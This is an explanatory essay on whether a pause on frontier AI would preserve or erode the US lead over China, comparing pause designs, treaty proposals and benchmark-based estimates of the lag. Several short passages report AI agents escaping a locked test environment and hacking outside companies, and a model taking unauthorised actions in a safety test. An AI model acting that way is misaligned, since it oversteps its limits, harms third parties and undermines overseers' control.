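# Would a global pause on frontier AI preserve or erode the American lead?

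## The dispute, and what a reader needs to follow it

A frontier AI pause is an agreement to stop or limit the development of AI systems more capable than today's best. American companies build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Some critics say a pause would lock in American dominance, while others say it would hand dominance to China. These complaints often don't contradict each other, because they concern different pauses or different kinds of lead.

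Those who think a pause would lock in the American lead argue that a country that is behind can catch up only by building better AI than it has now, which a pause would prevent. The leader, they say, would give up much less, because it would keep the best models, the revenue from them, a far larger stock of AI chips and the trade rules that prevent the follower from buying more. When the pause ended, the leader would still be ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who go further and treat the whole American argument over slowing down as an argument about how to contain China.

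The opposite case starts from the observation that following is easier than leading. The follower knows which approaches worked and can study the leader's products, and during a pause the leader is no longer advancing. If the follower never joined the pause, or joined and cheated, it catches up and keeps going, and the leader has given up its advantage for nothing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

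### From the 2023 letter to the pauses of 2026

The argument goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signatories, who included Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, said he would not comply.

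The China objection came about two weeks after the letter. On 6 April Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He wanted the industry to meet and agree on guardrails instead. China did not look like an obvious beneficiary that spring. Baidu had just launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, and lost $3 billion in market value because the launch was so disappointing. Schmidt also spoke as though China would not take part in the pause, although the signatories had addressed it to everyone. But the letter's wording made his objection stronger than he claimed, because the limit applied only to models above GPT-4. A company with weaker models, such as Baidu, could have kept training up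 to that level for six months without breaking the rules, while OpenAI paused.

Three years later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories made a more modest request in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need, because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test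 environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links the new interest in slowing down to that breach.

The first pauses by American laboratories followed within weeks. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later reported that it restarted that run on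 28 August. Around the start of September Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Nolan (2026) traces this pause to two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic described the pause more narrowly in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), saying it had paused some training environments while it added monitoring and made its test enclosures more secure.

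None of these was a frontier AI pause as defined above. Each company acted alone and for a matter of weeks, mainly to repair its own security, and the Center for American Progress notes that both largely restarted afterwards. The pauses were too short to show whether a follower would catch up. They do show how ambiguous the word "pause" is, since OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller runs in the same fortnight.

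### Training, chips and copying

Training builds a model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August, a model might attempt a programming task many times while automatic tests check its code. Software then adjusts the numbers so that the model is more likely to write code like the code that passed.

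Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using what training has produced. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the numbers inside the model don't change. Most pause proposals would not restrict inference. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause explains that both countries would slow the training of new systems and keep using existing ones. But laboratories also run models to write code and do research for the next generation, so running models and training new ones are not fully separate. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI temporarily stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

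Training and running an AI model both use compute, the processing power that AI chips supply. Developers can rent compute instead of owning it, including in other countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

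Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. The standard example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model comparable to the best American ones in January 2025. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, at a time when American companies were spending tens of millions. Better methods help a developer in much the same way as more chips, but an inspector who only counts chips will not see the improvement.

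Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its model Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that China's government calls such accusations unfounded. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories can also read about techniques that American laboratories have already proven, buy training material months later at a fraction of the price, or steal. Below, "diffusion" means all the ways in which the leader's advances reach the follower, and "own research" means the progress the follower would make without them.

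American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China's access to them. The restrictions on the most powerful AI chips date from 2022. Nvidia may not sell its best chips to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but the sales rules do not cover renting abroad, so ByteDance operates a cluster of those chips in Norway. Who gains from a pause depends a good deal on whether such rules stay the same, tighten or loosen during it.

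### Three things people call "the lead"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "lead", which people use for three quantities. The first is the capability gap, the distance between the best American and Chinese models on a common scale. The second is the lag, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. ChinaTalk cites an average lag of about seven months, based on public release dates. The third is the difference in compute, of which the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones.

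No simple rule converts one of these measures into another. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, estimates from past trends that 16 times the compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Analysts observe a lag of about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. The chip ratio and the observed lag can therefore both be accurate and still give very different impressions of how safe the American position is.

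A pause can also move the three in different directions. In an invented example, the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, the follower's scores 94, and each country gains one point a month, so the lag is six months. A pause then begins, in one of three versions.

| Version of the pause | Ability gap after 3 months | Lag after 3 months | Ability gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop all progress | 6 points | 9 months | 6 points |
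| Only the leader stops | 3 points | 6 months | Follower 6 points ahead |
| Neither may go above the leader's present level | 3 points | 6 months | None |

If both countries stop completely, the gap in ability stays the same but the lag keeps growing, because the follower is stuck at a level that the leader passed longer and longer ago. If only the leader stops, the gap halves in three months but the lag stays at six months, because the follower then has what the leader had three months before the pause. A government that watched only the lag would think its lead was intact almost until the day it vanished. In the last version, which again matches the 2023 letter's wording, both countries fully comply with the agreement and the American lead in ability still disappears.

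In all three cases, the compute lead can change independently of the ability lead. A ban on training does not stop anyone from building data centres unless it explicitly covers them. A leader that installs more chips than the follower every month could therefore lose its whole ability lead during the pause but finish with a larger compute lead, ready to pull ahead again. Conversely, if Washington relaxed export controls to get China to sign, a complete stop would hold the ability gap constant while the compute lead shrank.

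The example's weakest assumption is that the follower keeps its old speed. Some of that speed came from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn from a leader that has stopped. If the follower slowed to half a point a month, it would need twelve months to catch up, not six. The lag describes past progress, so it can't stand in for the catch-up time, which is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now. The dispute over whether a pause would "benefit China" is largely about catch-up time, but people often cite figures for the lag.

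### One country or two

If only the United States pauses, the effect on its lead depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the time the follower needs to catch up. If both countries pause, the follower's speed matters less, and the effect depends more on what the follower may still train, whether inspectors could find a hidden training run, and who may buy chips during the pause.

Debaters often confuse a global pause with a pause by one country. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China that each side could check, and the opponent keeps answering that China would race past an America that stopped alone. The supporter replies that almost nobody wants a one-country pause, and cites the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would have to sign. That seems fair about stopping, but it is less true of slowing down. ChinaTalk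 argues that the United States could restrict its own laboratories' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, and might not need an agreement with China to do so. It argues that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

A better argument for the opponent in the dialogue would have been that a joint pause becomes a one-country pause the day one side cheats or walks out. Estimates of what happens when the United States slows down alone are therefore useful for judging agreements too, because they indicate how much a defector would gain and how soon. They are also most of the available evidence, since neither government has come close to agreeing to a joint pause. President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up talks on AI's risks and benefits in late September 2026, but on 19 November Trump still told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed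 "globalist regulation" in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

To judge a particular pause, readers therefore first need to know which activities it freezes, for whom, and at what level. They also need to know how large the lead is when the pause begins, in ability and months as well as in chips. They can then estimate what the follower would gain during the pause, with separate estimates for better algorithms, learning from the leader, and additional chips, which depend heavily on export controls. Comparing the total gain with the initial lead gives a rough date by which the lead would be gone, if it would go at all. Without such a date, there is little basis for claiming that a pause would lock in the American lead or surrender it.

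## What exactly would be frozen

A pause could limit the size of training runs, the research behind them, the compute each country uses, or the release of finished models. Who gains depends first on which of these it limits. Suppose the leader's largest training run used 10²⁶ FLOP of compute (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation), ten times the follower's 10²⁵.

| Form of pause | Largest new runs, leader to follower | What can still change |
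|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling at the leader's present scale | Falls to 1:1 | Training methods, number of runs, chip stocks |
| Halt on capability research | Stays 10:1 | Chip stocks, use of existing models |
| Equal percentage cut in compute | Stays 10:1 | Training methods |
| Delay in releasing models | Starts at 10:1, with no limit | Everything inside the laboratories |

A training ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP works like the limit in the 2023 letter. The leader's runs stop growing immediately, while the follower may enlarge its own until they are the same size. This takes time because the follower needs more chips. If its last run took three months, one ten times larger would take two and a half years on the same hardware. Even with runs of equal size, the leader's models may still be better. It may know better methods, and it can use its spare chips to test more of them, since the ceiling doesn't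 limit the number of runs.

A low ceiling on training compute would favor the leader more than a ceiling at the frontier, which would let the follower catch up. If governments set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, below what both countries have already used, new training runs in both would immediately face the same limit. But the leader would still have the model it trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the follower could no longer train anything to match it. Unless the agreement also withdrew old models from use, this would protect the leader for some years, at least until training methods improved enough to make up the difference.

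Under a halt on capability research, neither country may look for better training methods or train a model better than its current best. If both comply, the gap in ability stays the same. But this depends on what counts as research. A halt that forbade only original research would let Chinese laboratories adopt techniques that American laboratories already use, so their models would keep improving until they had adopted all the known American methods. Compliance is also hard to check, because a small team can test some ideas on a few chips.

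If both countries cut their compute by half, the largest runs fall to 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ratio is still ten to one. If every tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain in ability, which is a simplification, the gap in ability between their best models also stays the same. The lag in months still grows, as it would under a complete stop. The weak point is the baseline, because a government that declares only 80 of its 100 chips and switches off half of those has cut its compute by only 40 per cent.

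Delaying the release of finished models would not stop training or research. The leader could privately scale from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP while the follower's new models approached the leader's old public ones. Public rankings would then show a shrinking lead even though the real lead was stable or growing. The follower would also wait longer for new outputs to imitate. But the leader would forgo revenue from its best model, leaving it less money for new chips. Short delays already happen. The Institute for Progress (IFP) mentions the American government's 30-day early access programme, which gives defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use a new model.

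Serious proposals combine several of these forms, and what they say about chips and publication can offset what they do to training.

### A low ceiling with a ban on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a complete treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can do it safely. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

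The proposed ceiling for a training run is low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running the models they had when the agreement began, but any further training run on those models could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

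At first, these terms would preserve the American lead in ability. American and Chinese companies would keep their best models, and nobody could train replacements. The thresholds do leave a small loophole, because a Chinese laboratory could train an old model on the outputs of a better American one in many short rounds, each below 10²² FLOP, without asking permission. How much the old model would improve depends on how well distillation works at such a small scale.

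Better training methods would eventually undo the arrangement, which is the main reason the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, the follower in the invented example could match the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP model with a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The size of computer cluster that inspectors had to find would shrink just as fast, until people could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer machines.

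Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress, according to the same estimate. A completely different approach to AI might need so little hardware that a limit on compute would not affect it. These arguments were made about safety, but they also apply to the American lead.

The draft therefore forbids or controls research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, faster AI chips and better ways to make them. Nobody could publish, teach or fund fully prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Developers could use only techniques from an approved list in any training run above 10²² FLOP, so that a laboratory could not secretly benefit from forbidden work. The paper argues that inspectors could enforce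 all this through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That seems plausible for large teams, but less so when a government wants its own researchers to continue.

The ban on publication would also help the leader, though less obviously, because American laboratories would no longer reveal new techniques to Chinese ones. Each side would keep whatever secrets it had on the first day. Inspections would work against this, since developers would have to show their code and training data before any medium-sized run. The draft would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but the authors accept that sensitive information might leak.

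The terms on chips are more favourable to the follower. Owners would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment. The United States could therefore keep blocking equipment sales, but it would have given up much of its case for withholding chips. Its compute lead could shrink for years while the gap in AI ability barely changed.

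Scher and colleagues themselves say one cost of the agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is right in that the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and chip sales and leaks could erode what remained over decades. But in the first few years, the design does more to preserve the lead than to cede it.

The draft would allow old models to keep running, partly because of a judgement in August 2025 that they were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now less plausible. The draft warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would have to control running them as well as training them. IFP has since reported an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models significantly outperformed people, given the same time, at making AI training faster. If models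 can do that, running them becomes a way to continue forbidden research. This would favor the leader, which has better models and more chips to run them on. Inspectors would struggle to catch it, because it is much easier to see whether chips are training a new model than to see what an existing model is working on.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, takes a different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, in its announcement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

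The plan has two pauses, separated by a period of capped training. In the late 2020s the two governments agree to regulate AI jointly. New training then stops everywhere while they negotiate, and inspectors check that chips run only existing models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length. In the early 2030s companies start training again under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause again at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The second pause ends around 2040 in the scenario, but Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, note that it could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

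The first stop would keep the gap in ability constant, as long as it also covered the follower's training. The shared ceiling would then close the gap. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the result "an enforced tie" and presents it as a reason for China to sign, because China is losing the race. Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, wrote small parts of the scenario. The digest quotes the same reasoning from the scenario, in which the United States has a significant lead in ability in 2029 and a compute advantage that would widen it. A smaller American lead is therefore part of the deal.

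The follower can catch up with the leader at the ceiling only if governments wait longer between increases than the follower needs to reach each new level. If the follower needed four months and governments raised the ceiling once a year, the leader would be ahead for four months out of every twelve. If governments raised it every two months, the follower would never reach the ceiling before it rose again.

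Under what Plan A calls total research transparency, companies at the frontier would have to open their algorithms to everyone, which would make it easier for the follower to catch up. Their model weights, the numbers that training produces, would stay secret, because secret projects could use open weights to catch up very quickly and anyone could remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, biological weapons. The follower would therefore receive the leader's methods but would still have to train its own models.

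Even so, the United States would lose more from this than from any other part of the plan. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems, supports the aim but says that America would have to "give up a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". The companies would also lose very valuable intellectual property. The essay predicts a more limited system, in which outside auditors see the research but the public does not. The ceiling could then stay the same, but American laboratories would keep many of their secrets and the follower would need longer to catch up.

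Plan A and the MIRI draft thus take opposite positions on publication, although both would slow AI down. One commenter on the project's announcement argued that sharing discoveries drives technical progress, and that governments should punish researchers for spreading them. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The choice matters for the American lead because a publication ban lets each country keep the secrets it has, while under compulsory openness the country with more secrets has more to lose.

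Another commenter preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and let algorithms improve at whatever pace was still possible, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. That would resemble an equal cut in compute if each country kept its share of the supply. If the countries instead divided new chips evenly, the American compute lead would shrink as old chips wore out.

In the version the project published, chips become more plentiful. Alexander describes joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new chips, and a search for existing ones. The project expects that search to find all but 1.5 per cent. Each country would put nearly all its chips in data centres that the other could audit. To deter either side from walking out, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. Each could then threaten the other's compute, and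 the owner would destroy it before losing it. The United States could still own more chips than China, but it could not count on having them if the agreement broke down.

The plan also addresses economic leads, which a ceiling on AI ability would not prevent. Companies could sell the permitted AI systems worldwide, and these would make economies grow extraordinarily fast. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, even though both countries used equally good AI. In the scenario, governments confine this growth to special zones that all sides monitor. Rodriguez and Cox add that nations would limit themselves to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. These growth rates are speculative, but a country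 with more chips can run more copies of equally good models.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a procedure for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing, but gives much less detail on how they would decide what to allow. This matters for the lead because, if both countries had to consent before the ceiling rose, a follower still below it would have a reason to delay, as it could keep improving while the leader waited. A leader confident of reaching the next level first would want the ceiling to rise quickly, and either country could present its position as a view about safety.

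### A pause that starts only past a threshold

IFP is not proposing a pause for now. In its report, a response to the July 2026 statement by laboratory employees, it tries to turn "pacing" into something a government could carry out. The report focuses on the use of AI to automate AI research. Officials and companies would first set a threshold by deciding which forms of this automation posed severe risks. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from the risky research to other work, such as running models for customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or protecting society against AI's effects.

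The report does not set the threshold. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that evaluates AI models, draw up guidelines with companies and outside experts. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily mean stopping, since IFP says paced research might still improve AI much faster than today. The proposal would not affect the American lead until the threshold applied to someone.

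A threshold based on what AI systems can do would probably affect the Americans first, because they would probably be the first to reach it, just as a training ceiling at the frontier affects the country with the largest runs. IFP puts the Chinese lag at about eight months, so if Chinese laboratories kept up their speed, they could continue for roughly that long after the Americans slowed, even if both countries had the same threshold. The American lead would shrink during that time, though less than under a full stop, because American companies would keep making some progress.

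IFP proposes enlarging the lead first. It recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights from theft. It thinks these measures could, in the best case, extend the American lead in ability to more than two years. The United States could then give up part of that lead to proceed more cautiously and still be ahead. The pacing mechanism would tend to reduce the lead, and the rest of the package is supposed to increase it by more. Whether the whole package preserves the lead therefore depends mostly on policies that a government could adopt without pacing.

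The report is more cautious about how to bring China in. It recommends talks on common guidelines and heavy investment in ways to verify how each country uses its chips, because rules that applied only at home might put American companies at a disadvantage. It also warns that pacing could become a euphemism for pausing if the verification technology is not ready. Inspectors who could not tell risky research from harmless use might have to shut down whole data centres. If both countries' data centres closed together, the shutdown could hold the gap better than IFP's targeted version. But far more services would be lost, and the larger American industry would bear more of that loss.

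IFP most wants to protect the running of models, which could give the leader something in return for slower research. According to the report, leading companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve existing ones to the public. Shifting much of that development compute to serving customers would greatly increase what they could sell. American models might gain users abroad and bring in more money while Chinese models caught up in ability.

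IFP's position on publishing research falls between MIRI's and Plan A's. It wants companies to voluntarily share more about how far AI has automated their research and about the general science of AI, such as how ability grows with compute, except for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. IFP believes this sharing would hardly affect the balance with China, because the main Chinese laboratories probably understand most of the information already. If that guess is wrong, the sharing would help those laboratories even if no threshold was ever crossed.

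## How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 ranged from "effectively closed" to nine months. Much of this disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a widely cited comparison of models called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one scale, because a single benchmark is useful only until new models solve nearly all of it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from item response theory, a way of comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty, meaning the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent,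 and another for how steeply scores rise with ability. Software then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores, so a model doesn't have to take every benchmark.

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model lagged the best American one by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

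A small change in one score can shift the lag measured on a single day by months. In mid-December 2025 the highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag was eight months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been only five months, measured from July, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max is much wider than half a point, from 139.8 to 153.2, so the three-year average is more reliable than any single day's figure.

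The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method with fewer benchmarks. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and placed it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, in December.

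Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter lag on cyber tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, rather than comparing countries, but both open models it tested in 2026 were Chinese. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, but warns readers not to apply that range to other abilities.

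### Why a few per cent can hide many months

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, by contrast puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 per cent and calls the gap "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. According to The Next Web (2026), it is based on ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model.

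The percentage itself means almost nothing, because in Arena's ratings, as in chess ratings, only the difference between two players matters. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, its predictions would stay the same but the American lead would fall to 1.6 per cent. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This advantage is small, but it concerns which answers people like, and votes on requests such as recipes don't show which model is better at finding flaws in an operating system. Stanford HAI also mentions research suggesting that high Arena ratings partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

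Percentages on ordinary tests mislead for a different reason, which CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 illustrate well.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |

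On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If the weaker model solves 97 per cent of some kind of task, or odds of about 32 to 1, the stronger model's odds are about 450 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. The lead looks small on such tasks because the weaker model already solves nearly all of them. If the weaker model solves 44 per cent of a harder kind of task, the same lead would take the stronger model to 92 per cent.

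A nearly solved test can even put the weaker model ahead. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, although Opus 4.6 was about 200 points stronger overall. On mathematics alone, DeepSeek had caught up with a model that Anthropic had released only two months earlier, but across all five fields it was eight months behind.

The same caution applies to figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, based on the LiveBench benchmark. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the American lead on LiveBench fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May, and to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released a new model in September. The direction is informative, but the final scores, 83.4 and 81.1, do not show how many months separate the models, and some of the narrowing could be due to scores bunching near the top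 of the scale.

### Lag and catch-up time

A pause's effect on the lead depends on the catch-up time, which even a perfect measurement of the lag would not give. scaling01 estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. In early results, it scored about 155.5 points on Epoch's index, a level American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The most capable American model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at an estimated 161. If trends continued, the best Chinese models would reach 161 around 7 March 2027, and Moonshot, whose own trend is steeper, would reach it around 23 December 2026.

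Counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April, the blogger puts the "forward-looking gap" at 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for China's overall trend. In a pause, catch-up time would be counted from the date the leader stopped. If American laboratories had stopped on 16 July and Chinese ones had carried on as before, catching up would take a little over five months for Moonshot, or nearly eight on the overall trend, based on the same projected dates.

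These numbers are rough. Mythos Preview's estimated score could be from 158 to 166. At its pace of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would need about two months to reach the low end of that range and nine to reach the high end. The projections also assume that Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace during an American pause.

### What distorts the figures

All the lags above use release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months, a personal estimate, to the American lead. Some correction is necessary because Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that counting Mythos in this way turns an apparent gap of under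 two months into one of about six. But the Chinese model in that comparison had not matched Mythos, so the six months is closer to a catch-up time than to a lag.

In a pause, the ability of unreleased models matters more than their dates. If an agreement stopped training but let companies keep the models they had already trained, the follower would have to match models the public had never seen. Estimates based on public scores would therefore understate the time needed to catch up. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, on the general problem: "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

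Developers also choose which results to publish, and they tune models to well-known tests. DeepSeek V4 appeared to be about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are private. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 covered either vision or multi-step work with software tools, and none covered cyber skills or biology. Kimi K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test that Epoch runs.

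American companies also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as an industry standard, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. If every company did this equally, the comparison between countries would still be valid. But the practice is more likely to make the trailing country look closer than it is, because raising a score on a known test costs less than improving a model across the board.

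The gap also varies a lot between fields. Kimi K3 came first in a public web design contest and was among the best at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI attaches a large margin of error to its cyber score, which rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The American lead would therefore look larger to a government that fears hacking than to one that cares most about programming. The programming gap may matter more for a pause, because programming skill lets AI speed up AI research, and in ChinaTalk's view programming is where Chinese models are closest to American ones.

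Public perceptions of the lead shift with each release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the announcement of Kimi K3, which then ranked third in the world on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Before that, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models.

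The lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it may fall by months. If a Chinese model is already behind, a new American model can push it down the rankings without changing the lag, though this does increase the capability gap and the catch-up time. This is why Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth added only two months to its lag, even though its capability gap became much larger.

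### Narrower until July, probably wider since

| Period or model | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025, average | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| January to September 2025, cyber only | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber only | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

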